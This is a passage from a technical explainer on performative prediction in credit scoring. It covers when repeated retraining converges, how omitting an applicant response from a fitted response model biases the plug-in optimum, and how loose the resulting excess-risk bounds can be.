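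Responders may also differ from other people in ways that the features don't show. For the old weights with b = −0.5 and σ² = 1, the risk is 1.25 when responding is unrelated to e. If e is +1 for everyone who responds and −1 for everyone else, the risk is only 0.25, because the responders' extra points partly make up for outcomes that the model would have underestimated. If the signs are reversed, the risk is 2.25. Kaur and colleagues prove that, whatever this dependence, the square roots of the risks under the true response and under a uniform reference response differ by at most the root-mean-square error in people's score changes. That error is 0.5 here, so the bound allows any risk between 0.25 and 2.25, and the last two examples reach these limits.

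The favourable case is plausible for a lender, because applicants who manage to pay down a balance before applying may also be better at repaying loans. The credit simulations discussed so far rule this out by assumption, since the strength of an applicant's response in them can depend only on the features.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues give conditions under which repeated retraining reaches a stable model, using two constants that describe the shape of the loss. The loss is *γ-strongly convex* if it curves upwards in θ by at least γ in every direction, so it has exactly one minimum. It is *β-smooth* if its gradient with respect to θ changes by at most β when either θ or the data point moves by one unit. These constants and the sensitivity ε of the distribution map determine how fast retraining converges.

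Let G(θ) be the model that results from retraining on D(θ), and compare the results of retraining on the data of two models, θ and θ′. (For simplicity, assume that θ can take any value.)

1. G(θ′) minimises the expected loss on D(θ′), so the average gradient there is zero. Replacing D(θ′) by D(θ) changes this average by at most β times W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)), and so by at most βε‖θ − θ′‖.
2. G(θ) minimises the expected loss on D(θ). By strong convexity, the average gradient at G(θ′) on these data has length at least γ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖.

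Putting these together gives

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − θ′‖.

If ε < γ/β, retraining any two models brings them closer together. There is then exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. If ε is larger, Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge.

The biased coin from the introduction converges at exactly this rate. Its loss has γ = β = 2, so the factor is ε. With μ = ε = 0.2, retraining takes θ from 0.2 to 0.24, then 0.248, then 0.2496, and the distance to 0.25 shrinks to a fifth each time.

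#### How far the stable model is from the optimum

The same kind of argument limits the distance d between the stable model and the optimum. Let L_z be the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. On the stable model's data, the optimal model has a higher loss than the stable one, by at least γd²/2. Moving to its own data can lower its loss by at most L_zεd. Since the optimal model has the lower performative risk, this reduction must make up for the worse fit. Therefore γd²/2 ≤ L_zεd, and

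d ≤ 2L_zε/γ.

For the coin, L_z is 1 if the predictions must be probabilities, so the bound is 0.2, and the actual distance is 0.083. The bound is most useful when the response is weak, because it then guarantees that a lender that only retrains will end up near the best model.

#### Outside the guarantee

The two-feature example doesn't meet these conditions. One data point cannot determine two weights, so the squared loss on a single case is not strongly convex, and with unbounded features there is no finite β. Retraining converges anyway, and near the stable point each round cuts the distance to it by about 70%. If the strength of 0.5 is replaced by a general k, again with no intercept, the retraining rule becomes θ₁ = 1/(1 + k²φ₁²), which converges if k is below 2. At k = 3 the weight eventually alternates between about 0.873 and 0.127. The large weight causes a large shift, so retraining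 gives the feature little weight. People then change it much less, which makes it more informative, and the next round gives it a large weight again. The excess error alternates between about 5.2 and 0.76, whereas a model that ignored the feature would have an excess error of 1. The same cycle occurs with a refitted intercept if half of the people respond with strength 6 and the others not at all.

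Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that the factor εβ/γ cannot be improved without further assumptions, since some problems satisfy all the conditions and converge no faster. They also show that training on data from earlier rounds as well has limited benefit under the conditions of Perdomo and colleagues, since for some problems no weighted combination of past datasets can reduce the factor to less than half of εβ/γ.

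Finding a stable point by methods other than retraining is also hard in general. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues show in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once performative effects even slightly exceed the threshold below which retraining converges, computing an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, even with a quadratic loss. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for that problem. This is a worst-case result, and specific problems can be much easier. With a uniform shift and a free intercept, for example, a stable point is trivial to find however strong the effects are.

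Theorems that require the loss to be convex in the parameters don't cover neural networks. Mofakhami and colleagues assume that the loss is strongly convex in the prediction, as squared error is, and that models with similar predictions lead to similar data, as measured by the χ² divergence. In their resampling model, everyone's chance of rejection is at least δ. If the set of available prediction functions is convex, each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable predictions by at most (1 − δ)/δ, which is 1/9 when δ = 0.9. For neural networks, the guaranteed factor is twice as large, and retraining may only reach a neighbourhood of the stable model.

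Khorsandi and colleagues also improve the convergence rate in this setting, where using old data helps more. Averaging the last two datasets guarantees convergence in some problems where the performative effects are up to 15% too strong for ordinary retraining. In their credit-scoring experiment, which uses the resampling model, they measured how much each model's loss changed when people responded to the model. Training on the last two datasets instead of only the latest nearly halved this change in the early rounds.

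### The credit-scoring simulation

In the credit simulation of Perdomo and colleagues, the lender fits a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Applicants then change the three strategic features by

x_S → x_S − εθ_S,

where θ_S contains the weights on those features. The lender retrains on the new records, and in the next round the applicants start again from their original features.

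The response strengths in these experiments include ε = 0.01 and ε = 80. If a strategic feature has a weight of 0.1, every applicant moves it by a thousandth of a standard deviation at ε = 0.01 and by eight standard deviations at ε = 80. A shift of eight standard deviations is hard to imagine for something like the number of open credit lines, so high values of ε are a stress test of the algorithm rather than a forecast of what borrowers would do.

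*Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe, 2022) reports a rerun of the experiment that compared ordinary retraining with a robust variant. Ordinary retraining converged at ε = 0.01, came within a small neighbourhood of a fixed model at ε = 10, and did not settle at ε = 100. The result at ε = 10 is better than the theory guarantees, because the theory requires ε < γ/β. Since β is at least as large as γ by definition, this condition fails whenever ε ≥ 1.

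#### Why the shift doesn't vanish

But every applicant in this simulation moves by the same amount, so an intercept can correct for the shift. With a free intercept, exact retraining would keep the weights it learned on the original data and adjust only the intercept. It would settle after at most two rounds for any ε, including 100.

The penalty probably explains this. Perdomo and colleagues write their objective as the logistic loss plus (λ/2)‖θ‖², which penalises every entry of θ, and they include no separate intercept. So either the model has no intercept, or the intercept is one of the penalised entries and each correction the lender makes to it adds to the penalty.

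The two-feature example shows how much difference this makes. Add a penalty of λb² to the squared error and let the learner choose b. If the first feature has shifted by s, the best choice is b = −θ₁s/(1 + λ), and the shift still adds

θ₁²s² · λ/(1 + λ)

to the objective. With λ = 0 nothing is left, and as λ grows the result approaches that of a model without an intercept. At λ = 1 the stable first weight is about 0.907 and the excess error is about 0.051, compared with 0.152 when there is no intercept. Even a small penalty matters if the shift is large enough. With λ = 0.01 and a shift of eight standard deviations, the remaining term is about 0.63θ₁². Logistic loss has no such simple formula, but the learner faces the same trade-off between a good fit and a small intercept.

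The released code differs from the published formula. In WhyNot, a Python package that includes the credit simulator, the model has an intercept that is not penalised, so exact retraining with that code should settle at every ε. It is unclear which version produced the published curves. Numerical error could also contribute, since an optimiser may stop too early when some features lie far from zero. The package also has an option that lets applicants keep their changes from one round to the next. With this option on, even an unpenalised intercept would always lag one round behind.

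The simulation is a reasonable test of whether retraining converges, but a poor guide to how much gaming would hurt a real lender. Real applicants would not all respond equally, and the simulation omits the lasting damage this unevenness does. However, its treatment of the intercept can make a harmless uniform shift look harmful.

### How much stable models rely on strategic features

Resampling is an extremely uneven response, because some people keep their strategic features while others have theirs replaced with another person's. Mofakhami and colleagues contradict themselves when they interpret the stable model in this setting. They first write that the stable classifier "relies less on non-strategic features", but two sentences later they describe a model that shifts its reliance from the strategic features to the non-strategic ones.

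Only the second version fits the reasoning of Mofakhami and colleagues. During retraining, the same person appears several times with the same fixed features and outcome, but with strategic features drawn at random from other records. The model therefore learns that the strategic features do little to predict the outcome. The researchers present this as an intuition, not a measured result.

The two-feature example supports the intuition and quantifies it. Suppose a share g of people, chosen at random, replace their first feature with a stranger's. The variance of the feature stays at 1, but its covariance with the outcome falls from 1 to 1 − g, and so does its best weight. In the setting with δ = 0.9, at least 90% of people resample. With g = 0.9 in the example, the weight would fall to 0.1, and the feature would lower the squared error by only 0.01, compared with 1 before anyone responded.

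The weight on the fixed feature stays at 1 throughout, so the model relies more on that feature only in the sense that it makes up a larger share of the prediction. A linear model would increase the weight itself only if the fixed feature were correlated with the strategic one, as in the example with a correlation of 0.5. Mofakhami and colleagues assume the two kinds of feature are independent, so in a linear version of their model the fixed features could not supply any of the lost information.

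## Leaving a responsive feature out of the model of the response

Retraining doesn't require a theory of how people respond, but at best it leads to a stable model. A learner that wants the performative optimum can use the method that Lin and Zrnic presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, *plug-in performative optimization*. It has three steps:

1. Draw trial models θ₁, …, θₙ from an exploration distribution, deploy them one at a time, and record a data point zᵢ under each.
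2. Fit a response model to the pairs (θᵢ, zᵢ).
3. Treat the fitted response model as the true distribution map, and find the θ with the lowest performative risk under it.

The third step needs computation but no new data, because the learner can use the fitted response model to simulate the response to any θ as many times as needed. All of its information about the response therefore comes from the trial models in the first step.

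Miller and colleagues had proposed a version of this for location families. Their learner draws the trial weights from a standard normal distribution and estimates the shift matrix by least squares. It then deploys the all-zero model n more times to sample the data when people have nothing to respond to. Their analysis assumes that the true map is a location family.

Lin and Zrnic let the response model be wrong, which adds misspecification error to the statistical error. The statistical error comes from having only n trials and shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The misspecification error remains however many trials the learner runs. If the family of response models contains the true map, there is no misspecification error, and the plug-in solution approaches the performative optimum as the number of trials grows. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026)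 bounds the distance between the plug-in solution and the performative optimum when the family doesn't contain the true map, provided that the loss is bounded and one of the two risk functions is strongly convex.

Leaving out a feature's response is a misspecification of this kind, though Lin and Zrnic don't simulate it. In their simulations, the model has the wrong shape for the response, through a quadratic term or the wrong cost function.

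### One missing column

Suppose that the true distribution map is the location family

z = z₀ + M̃θ_I,

where z₀ has mean zero, I is the set of weights that cause movement, and M̃ is the true shift matrix. The learner overlooks one of these weights, θ_miss. Its response model is

z = z₀ + Mθ_I′,

where I′ contains the other weights in I. The learner chooses M by least squares, so it minimises the average of ‖zᵢ − Mθᵢ,I′‖² over the trials.

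For example, a lender's applicants might respond with strength 0.5 on utilisation and 2 on the number of open credit lines, with no interaction. Both features have their signs reversed to keep the weights positive, so a positive weight rewards low utilisation or few lines. If the lender overlooks the response to the weight on credit lines, M has a single column, for the weight on utilisation. That column still has an entry for credit lines, because the lender records them. The response model can therefore predict that applicants will close credit lines, but only as a reaction to the weight on utilisation.

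With unlimited trials, the fitted matrix tends to a limit M*, which follows in two steps.

1. At the least-squares solution, the residual has an average product of zero with every included weight: E[(z − M*θ_I′)θ_I′ᵀ] = 0. Solving for M* gives M* = E[zθ_I′ᵀ](E[θ_I′θ_I′ᵀ])⁻¹.
2. Now substitute the truth, z = z₀ + M̃_I′θ_I′ + M̃_missθ_miss, where M̃_I′ contains the included columns and M̃_miss is the missing one. The term z₀ contributes nothing, because it has mean zero and is independent of the trial weights. The included columns reproduce themselves.

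The result is

M* = M̃_I′ + M̃_miss · E[θ_missθ_I′ᵀ](E[θ_I′θ_I′ᵀ])⁻¹.

The factor after M̃_miss is a row vector, γᵀ, whose entries are the coefficients from a least-squares regression of the omitted weight on the included ones. Column j of the fitted M* is therefore M̃_j + γ_jM̃_miss, its own response plus a multiple of the missing one.

Econometricians call this extra term *omitted-variable bias*. Peng Ding's textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) derives it by comparing two regressions. The long regression explains Y by X₁ and X₂, with coefficients β₁ and β₂. The short regression leaves out X₁, and its coefficient on X₂ is

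β₂ + δβ₁,

where δ is the coefficient from regressing X₁ on X₂. Statisticians know this as Cochran's formula, after a 1938 paper by Cochran, who credited it to Fisher. In the lending example Y is the applicants' data, X₂ is the weight on utilisation, and X₁ is the weight on credit lines. The omitted variable is thus a weight in the lender's own predictor, not a characteristic of the applicants.

In the textbook's main example, a researcher estimates the effect of a treatment from observational data, and the omitted variable is an unmeasured confounder. The researcher can't know or change δ. A learner that runs trials is much better off because it sets θ_miss itself in every trial and chooses the exploration distribution, which alone determines γ.

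Subtracting the predicted shift from the true one gives the error that remains at a model θ:

M̃_Iθ_I − M*θ_I′ = M̃_miss(θ_miss − γᵀθ_I′),

where M̃_I is the full matrix M̃. If γ = 0, the fitted columns are correct and the error is simply M̃_missθ_miss, the response that the learner left out. Otherwise the included weights stand in for part of the omitted one, and the error is the part they fail to reproduce.

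### Independent trial weights are not enough

Lin and Zrnic state that M* = M̃_I′ if the exploration distribution is a product distribution, which means that the learner draws each weight independently of the others. This condition isn't quite sufficient. Independence gives

E[θ_missθ_j] = E[θ_miss]E[θ_j],

which is zero only if one of the two means is zero. It would be enough for the omitted weight to have mean zero, but a learner that doesn't know which weight it has overlooked should centre them all. The standard normal trials of Miller and colleagues satisfy this.

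The slip is minor, because Lin and Zrnic do assume mean-zero exploration in a later result on location families. But it's easy to repeat in practice, because they suggest drawing trial models uniformly from the set of allowed models, and that set isn't centred on zero if a lender only considers positive weights.

Suppose the lender draws both weights independently and uniformly from [0, 1]. Then E[θ_missθ_j] = ½ × ½ = ¼ and E[θ_j²] = ⅓, so

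γ = (1/4)/(1/3) = 0.75.

The fitted column for the weight on utilisation is the true column plus three quarters of the missing one: (0.5, 0) + 0.75 × (0, 2) = (0.5, 1.5). The true weight has no effect on credit lines, but under the fitted response model, rewarding low utilisation makes applicants close credit lines, and this effect is three times the effect on utilisation.

With k included weights, all independent and uniform on [0, 1], each fitted column receives a share 3/(1 + 3k) of the missing column. As k goes from 1 to 3 to 9, this share falls from 0.75 to 0.3 to about 0.11, but the total over all fitted columns rises from 0.75 to 0.9 to about 0.96.

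#### Adding an intercept to the response model

The leak arises because the omitted response has a nonzero average over the trials, and a fit without a constant term absorbs some of this average into its coefficients. The lender can avoid this by adding an intercept c to the response model and fitting z = c + Mθ_I′ + z₀. This constant is part of the predicted features and is separate from the intercept in the lender's score. The coefficients in γ then depend on covariances instead of average products, and independent weights have zero covariance. The fitted column for utilisation returns to its correct value of (0.5, 0).

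Subtracting each trial weight's average before fitting has the same effect on the columns. *Linear Model and Extensions* shows that including an intercept does not change the slopes once every regressor has mean zero.

The omitted response still occurs, and its average is now included in the intercept, which equals 0.5M̃_miss. In the example, the response model therefore predicts that the number of credit lines will move by one standard deviation whatever the score, even if the score ignores credit lines and nobody has a reason to close any.

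A lender can also keep the slopes from this fit but replace the intercept with a baseline taken from deployments of the all-zero model. The response model is then exactly right for every score that ignores credit lines, but less accurate for scores that heavily reward closing them. The table gives the error of each approach as a multiple of the missing column, when all weights lie between 0 and 1.

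| Response model | Error at (θ_j, θ_miss) | Root-mean-square error over the trials | Largest error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No intercept | θ_miss − 0.75θ_j | 0.38 | 1 |
| Intercept | θ_miss − 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| Correct slopes, baseline from the all-zero model | θ_miss | 0.58 | 1 |

The fit without an intercept has a wrong column, yet it predicts the trial data better than the correct column combined with a baseline from the all-zero model. Least squares picks the matrix with the smallest average squared error on the trials, so a leak helps if it captures some of the movement that the learner left out of the model.

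Fitting an intercept removes the error caused by the omitted feature's average, but not the error caused by its correlation with the features in the model. In another example from Lin and Zrnic, a coin comes up heads with probability ½ + μθ + cθ², and the learner fits ½ + βθ to trials with θ uniform on [0, 1]. The fitted slope tends to μ + 0.75c, so it again includes three quarters of the omitted coefficient. Because θ and θ² rise together, the error remains when the learner also fits the intercept, and it grows from 0.75c to c.

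### How correlated trials hide the omission

A cautious lender might make its existing score somewhat stricter or more lenient by scaling all the weights up or down together, and probably wouldn't draw weights at random. Scaling is a sensible way to limit the harm from bad trial models, but it prevents the lender from detecting a response that its model omits.

Suppose a score has no intercept and two independent features with variance 1. The best weights for the original data are (1, 1), and people respond to each weight with strength 0.5. The lender's response model includes only the weight on the first feature. In every trial the two weights are equal, so γ = 1 and the fitted column is (0.5, 0.5). The response model therefore predicts that a unit of weight on the first feature moves both features by 0.5. This prediction is exactly right for every trial model, so more trials of the same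 kind would never reveal a problem.

The third step of the protocol searches over all models, including those with unequal weights. In the fitted response model, weight on the first feature moves both features and weight on the second moves neither, so shifting weight from the first to the second appears beneficial. The plug-in solution is about (0.575, 0.880), while the true optimum is about (0.682, 0.682). At the plug-in solution, the response model predicts that both features will move by 0.288, but the second actually moves by 0.440.

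So the optimisation moves away from the models in the trials and toward models where the omission matters. In this example, the lender would have found the true optimum if it had restricted the third step to scores with equal weights, because the response model is correct for all such scores.

Perfect correlation is an extreme case, and the usual advice rules it out. Lin and Zrnic suggest a Gaussian exploration distribution with a full-rank covariance matrix, which means that no weight is an exact linear function of the others. Miller and colleagues note that any such distribution with light enough tails would work for their algorithm. Full rank is enough if the response model includes every column, since least squares can then separate the effects of correlated weights given enough data, but it is not enough if a column is missing. For example, two weights with a correlation of 0.95 have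 a full-rank covariance matrix, but if they also have mean zero and equal variances, leaving out one weight's column adds 95% of that column to the estimate of the other.

The correlation also makes the omission harder to detect. Leaving out a variable normally inflates the residuals of a regression. *Linear Model and Extensions* shows that the expected estimate of the noise variance rises by an amount that depends only on the part of the omitted variable that the included ones can't reproduce. In the example of the lender that overlooks the response on credit lines, suppose the trial weights have mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. The number of lines has variance 1 among applicants before they respond. If the weights are independent, the omitted response adds 2² × 0.5² = 1, so the unexplained variance doubles. If their correlation is 0.95, it adds less than 0.1, which a lender could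 easily attribute to a slightly more varied group of applicants.

*Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Brown and colleagues, 2016) defines a regression model as misspecified if its best-fitting coefficients depend on the distribution of the regressors. This definition fits the situation here well, with the trial weights as the regressors. The fitted column for utilisation is (0.5, 0) with independent, centred trials, (0.5, 1.5) with uniform trials and no intercept, and (0.5, 1.9) with a correlation of 0.95. The applicants behave the same way in all three cases, and each column is the best fit for its own trials.

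Buja, Brown and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations I*, warn that a wrong model looks closer to correct over a narrow range of regressors. They add that with several regressors, the effect of their distribution may be almost impossible to diagnose from summaries of one regressor at a time. For example, a lender might truthfully report that it varied both weights over the whole range from 0 to 1, without mentioning that the two weights always moved together.

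#### Correlation by chance

Drawing the weights independently removes the correlation only on average. Cochran's formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds exactly in every sample, with γ computed from the weights the learner deployed. If a lender deploys 25 models with independent, centred weights of equal variance, the sample value of γ for one included weight will typically be about 0.2 in magnitude. The estimated column for that weight will then be off, by chance, by about a fifth of the missing column, with a random sign.

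Recording more applicants under each model doesn't reduce the leak, because γ depends only on the trial weights. In the theory, each trial model counts as one data point. A real lender would see thousands of applicants under each of a few models, so it could have a huge dataset and still have a large leak.

With so few deployments, a planned design is safer than random draws. For two weights, four trial models are enough. Setting each weight to +a or −a, in all four combinations, makes each weight's average and the correlation between the weights exactly zero. If negative weights are unacceptable, the lender can use a low and a high value instead and add an intercept to the response model.

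### The size of the misspecification

The misspecification η_W is the largest Wasserstein-1 distance, over all allowed models, between the true data distribution and the distribution that the best-fitting response model predicts. The subscript W distinguishes it from versions that use other distances. Lin and Zrnic's guarantee for the plug-in solution weakens in proportion to η_W.

For an omitted column, both distributions are shifted copies of the distribution of z₀. By the pure-shift result, the distance between them is exactly the length of the difference between the shifts:

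W₁(D(θ), D_M*(θ)) = ‖M̃_miss‖ · |θ_miss − γᵀθ_I′|,

where D_M* is the fitted response model. In the clean case, γ = 0, the largest value occurs where |θ_miss| is largest. If its maximum over the allowed models is B, then

η_W = B‖M̃_miss‖.

Lin and Zrnic write this with ≤ instead of =, because they assume only that |θ_miss| is at most B. If some allowed model has |θ_miss| = B, the two sides are equal, because the pure-shift result is an equality.

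In the lending example, ‖M̃_miss‖ is 2. If the weight on credit lines can be as large as 1, η_W is 2, or two standard deviations of movement that the response model doesn't predict. Capping the weight at 0.2 reduces η_W to 0.4. Capping it at zero removes the feature from the score, which also removes the misspecification.

Neither the number of trials nor the amount of noise appears in this formula. The exploration distribution does matter once γ is no longer zero. If every weight can range from −B to B, the worst case is a model whose omitted weight is B and whose included weights are all at their limits, with signs that make the errors add up. This gives

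η_W = B(1 + Σ|γ_j|)‖M̃_miss‖.

With one included weight and γ = 0.95, η_W is 1.95 times its value in the clean case. Correlated trials reduce the typical error on the trial data by more than two thirds compared with independent trials, but they nearly double the worst error elsewhere.

The problem is milder when the trial weights are drawn uniformly from [0, 1] and the model is fitted without an intercept. As long as the allowed weights also lie in [0, 1], the leak is subtracted from the omitted weight in the error, so the largest error is still ‖M̃_miss‖. Lin and Zrnic's formula then gives this maximum correctly, even though the fitted column is wrong. If the lender later allows weights down to −1, the largest error rises to 1.75‖M̃_miss‖.

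#### When the response is not a pure shift

If some people respond more than others, the true data are no longer a shifted copy of the predicted data. The formula, with M̃_miss as the average response, then gives only a lower bound, because W₁ is never less than the distance between the two means.

The lower bound can be loose. In the earlier case where 80% of people moved by 0.5 and the response model moved everyone by 0.4, the means agreed, so the bound would be zero, yet W₁ could be as large as 0.16. The same can happen when the response model omits a column but has an intercept, because the intercept predicts the average of the omitted response for everyone.

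A learner that suspects an omission could make the third step more cautious. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a robust method that minimises the risk under the worst distribution map in a set around the best guess. This protects against an omitted response only if the set includes the true map. A set of all maps within Wasserstein distance η_W of the fitted map is large enough, but the learner can't calculate η_W without knowing the size of the column it left out.

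### Several missing columns, or a missing row

The derivation barely changes when the learner overlooks a whole set U of weights. The population version of Cochran's formula in *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), also by Ding, already allows several omitted variables, each with its own regression on the included ones. Collect the coefficients from these regressions in a matrix Γ, with one row per omitted weight. Then

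M* = M̃_I′ + M̃_UΓ,

and the remaining error is M̃_U(θ_U − Γθ_I′). If the trial weights are centred and uncorrelated, Γ = 0 and η_W is the largest value of ‖M̃_Uθ_U‖ over the allowed models. When the length of θ_U can be at most R in any direction, this is R times the largest singular value of M̃_U.

Errors from different columns can add up or cancel. In the earlier case where utilisation and credit lines interact, the two columns of K are (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3). Omitting only the column for credit lines causes an error of 0.745 per unit of weight. If the lender omits both columns and both weights equal 1, the error is only 0.471, because each response partly undoes the other. But if one weight is 1 and the other −1, the error is 1.414. Omitting more columns therefore raises the worst-case error, even though it may reduce the error at a particular model.

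A learner can also omit a row, by assuming that a feature never moves whatever the weights are. This is the more natural mistake for a lender that thinks of credit lines as fixed, since it would simply use the recorded numbers from before deployment. Least squares fits each row separately, because the squared error is a sum over the entries of z. So if the learner includes all the columns, a missing row doesn't distort the others, and correlated trials cause no leak. The error is the movement of that one feature, |M̃_rθ_I|, where M̃_r is the missing row. If each weight can range from −B to B, then

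η_W = B × (the sum of the absolute entries of M̃_r).

When costs don't interact, the distinction has no effect on η_W. The row and the column for credit lines each contain a single non-zero entry, the same one, so with clean trials η_W is 2B whether the lender omits the row, the column or both. With the interaction it does matter:

| What the lender leaves out | η_W with clean trials |
| --- | --- |
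| The column for credit lines | 0.745B |
| The row for credit lines | B |
| Both | 1.054B |

Omitting the row causes the larger error by this measure, because credit lines respond to both weights and the lender misses both responses. Part of this error can be harmless. If the score gives credit lines no weight, they still change when the lender rewards low utilisation, and η_W counts that change although it doesn't affect anyone's score.

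## How much accuracy the omission can cost

The misspecification η_W measures errors in the predicted data, but a lender cares about how much worse its chosen model performs. Lin and Zrnic connect the two with a bound on the excess risk of the plug-in solution. The bound holds under weak assumptions, but it can be very loose for an omitted response, because a small omission usually increases risk much less than one would expect from its size.

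### From wrong data to a worse model

Let PR(θ) be the true performative risk of a model θ, PR*(θ) its predicted risk under the best-fitting response model, and PRₙ(θ) its predicted risk under the response model the learner fits to n trials. The misspecification error is the largest gap between PR and PR* over all allowed models, and the statistical error is the largest gap between PR* and PRₙ. PRₙ(θ) therefore differs from PR(θ) by at most g, the sum of these two errors.

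The plug-in solution θ̂ minimises PRₙ, so:

1. PR(θ̂) ≤ PRₙ(θ̂) + g, by the definition of g.
2. PRₙ(θ̂) ≤ PRₙ(θ_PO), because no model has a lower predicted risk than θ̂.
3. PRₙ(θ_PO) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + g, again by the definition of g.

Putting these together gives

PR(θ̂) − PR(θ_PO) ≤ 2(misspecification error + statistical error).

The factor of 2 allows for the worst case, in which the predicted risk is too low for the chosen model and too high for the best one.

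Now suppose that the loss changes by at most L when a data point moves by one unit. The predicted data are at most η_W away from the true data, so the misspecification error is at most Lη_W. The same argument covers the statistical error. In a location family, the pure-shift result gives the distance between the predictions of the fitted and best-fitting response models as ‖(M̂ − M*)θ‖, where M̂ is the matrix fitted to n trials. Lin and Zrnic show that, under regularity conditions, the error in M̂ is at most a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/n) with probability 1 − δ. Here d is the number of weights plus the number of entries in a data point. The result is

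excess risk ≤ 2Lη_W + C√((d + log(1/δ))/n),

where C depends on L, the largest allowed model and the trials. For other response models, d is the number of fitted parameters and the second term gains a factor of √(log n). With one omitted column and clean trials, the first term is 2LB‖M̃_miss‖.

Lin and Zrnic also prove a version for total variation distance. If the loss is at most B_ℓ in absolute value, the excess risk is at most 4B_ℓη_TV plus a statistical term, where η_TV is the largest total variation distance between the true and predicted data. This version works well when a few people behave unpredictably. If 1% of applicants move by 100 standard deviations, the total variation distance is at most 0.01, while W₁ can be 1.

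The total variation bound works badly for an omitted response, because almost everyone then moves a little, and total variation distance ignores how small the movement is. Suppose a location family shifts everyone's number of credit lines by a tenth of a line and the response model misses this. Credit lines come in whole numbers, so the predicted and actual distributions don't overlap, and η_TV is 1. The bound is then 4B_ℓ, although no model can have an excess risk above 2B_ℓ. The bound is uninformative once η_TV reaches ½.

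### A bound of 2.7 for a loss of 0.09

The Wasserstein version can be uninformative too. Suppose that each data point is a single number,

z = 1 + 0.3θ + u,

where the noise u is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. The learner predicts z by θ itself, with θ between 0 and 1.5, and its loss is (z − θ)². The true performative risk is (1 − 0.7θ)² + 1/12. It is lowest at θ = 1/0.7, or about 1.43, where only the noise variance of 0.083 remains.

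A learner that knows the baseline distribution but ignores the response minimises (1 − θ)² + 1/12 and deploys θ = 1. The data then centre on 1.3, so the excess risk is 0.3² = 0.09. This is about equal to the noise variance of 1/12, so the omission roughly doubles the learner's mean squared error.

The response model omits a shift of up to 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45, so η_W = 0.45. The slope of the loss in z is 2(z − θ), which reaches its largest value, 3, at θ = 0 and z = 1.5. The learner knows the baseline, so there is no statistical error. The bound is therefore 2 × 3 × 0.45 = 2.7, which is 30 times the actual excess risk. Even the worst allowed model, θ = 0, has an excess risk of only 1.

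About half of this slack, in multiplicative terms, comes from the Wasserstein step. The largest gap between the true and predicted risks is 0.2475, at θ = 1.5, so using the misspecification error directly would give a bound of 0.495. The Wasserstein step is looser because it multiplies the steepest slope, at θ = 0, by the largest missed shift, at θ = 1.5. No model has both, since nothing shifts at θ = 0.

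The remaining slack, from 0.495 down to 0.09, comes from comparing θ̂ with the optimum. Step 2 of the derivation uses only the fact that the predicted risk of θ̂ is no higher than that of θ_PO. In this example it is 0.184 lower, and the bound does not include that difference.

### Why the cost grows with the square

If the response is k instead of 0.3, ignoring it costs k², while the bound is 9k. (This holds for k up to ⅓, above which the best θ would exceed 1.5.)

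| Response k | Excess risk from ignoring it | Wasserstein bound | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03 | 0.0009 | 0.27 | 300 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 2.7 | 30 |

The risk is flat at its minimum, so a model slightly away from the optimum is only very slightly worse. To make this precise, suppose that the performative risk itself is λ-strongly convex. Then

PR(θ_PO) ≥ PR(θ̂) + ∇PR(θ̂)ᵀ(θ_PO − θ̂) + (λ/2)‖θ_PO − θ̂‖².

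Whatever θ_PO is, the right-hand side is at least PR(θ̂) − ‖∇PR(θ̂)‖²/(2λ). Rearranging gives

PR(θ̂) − PR(θ_PO) ≤ ‖∇PR(θ̂)‖²/(2λ).

If θ̂ lies in the interior of the set of allowed models, the gradient of the predicted risk is zero at θ̂, so ∇PR(θ̂) equals the error in the predicted gradient. Miller and colleagues use this argument to analyse their two-stage method, assuming an interior solution. The bound on the excess risk also holds at the boundary of any convex set of models if the gradient error replaces ∇PR(θ̂).

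Omitting a response makes the gradient wrong in two ways. The learner evaluates the loss on data in the wrong place, and it ignores that changing θ moves the data. When the response is small, both errors are proportional to it, so the bound on the excess risk grows with the square of the response. At θ = 1 in the example, the first error contributes −0.60 to the gradient and the second +0.18, for a total of −0.42. With λ = 0.98, the bound is 0.42²/1.96 = 0.09, which equals the excess risk exactly.

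Sampling error follows the same rule. Miller and colleagues prove that, under strong convexity and a correct location family, the excess risk falls in proportion to 1/n, whereas Lin and Zrnic's general bound gives only 1/√n. Similarly, in control theory, an engineer may estimate how a system works and then act as if the estimate were exact. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) prove in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that the resulting loss scales with the square of the estimation error. An earlier guarantee for a different algorithm was linear.

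#### When the risk is not strongly convex

Strong convexity of the loss doesn't guarantee strong convexity of the performative risk. For a location family, Miller and colleagues show that λ is at least

γ − 2εβ + γ_zσ²,

where γ and γ_z are the strong convexity constants of the loss in θ and in the data, β is its smoothness, ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map, and σ is the smallest factor by which the shift matrix can multiply a vector's length. In the example this is 2 − 1.2 + 0.18 = 0.98, the exact value.

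When only some features respond, some changes in θ don't move the data, so σ is zero and the last term disappears. The remaining expression is positive only if ε is below γ/(2β), which is half the threshold for repeated retraining to converge. The logistic loss used in the credit simulation isn't strongly convex in the features, so the guarantee requires a weak response there too.

Without strong convexity or another assumption about the risk, the linear bound can't be improved much. Suppose that z has a baseline mean of zero and rises by 0.3θ when people react to θ, which lies between 0 and 1, and that the loss is z − 0.01θ. The learner omits the response and fits a constant to trials spread evenly over the range of θ. It therefore predicts a mean z of 0.15 for every model and chooses θ = 1 to get the largest reduction from the 0.01θ term. The true risk is 0.29θ, so the best choice is θ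 = 0 and the excess risk is 0.29. Here L = 1 and η_W = 0.15, which gives a bound of 0.30.

### Which omissions matter

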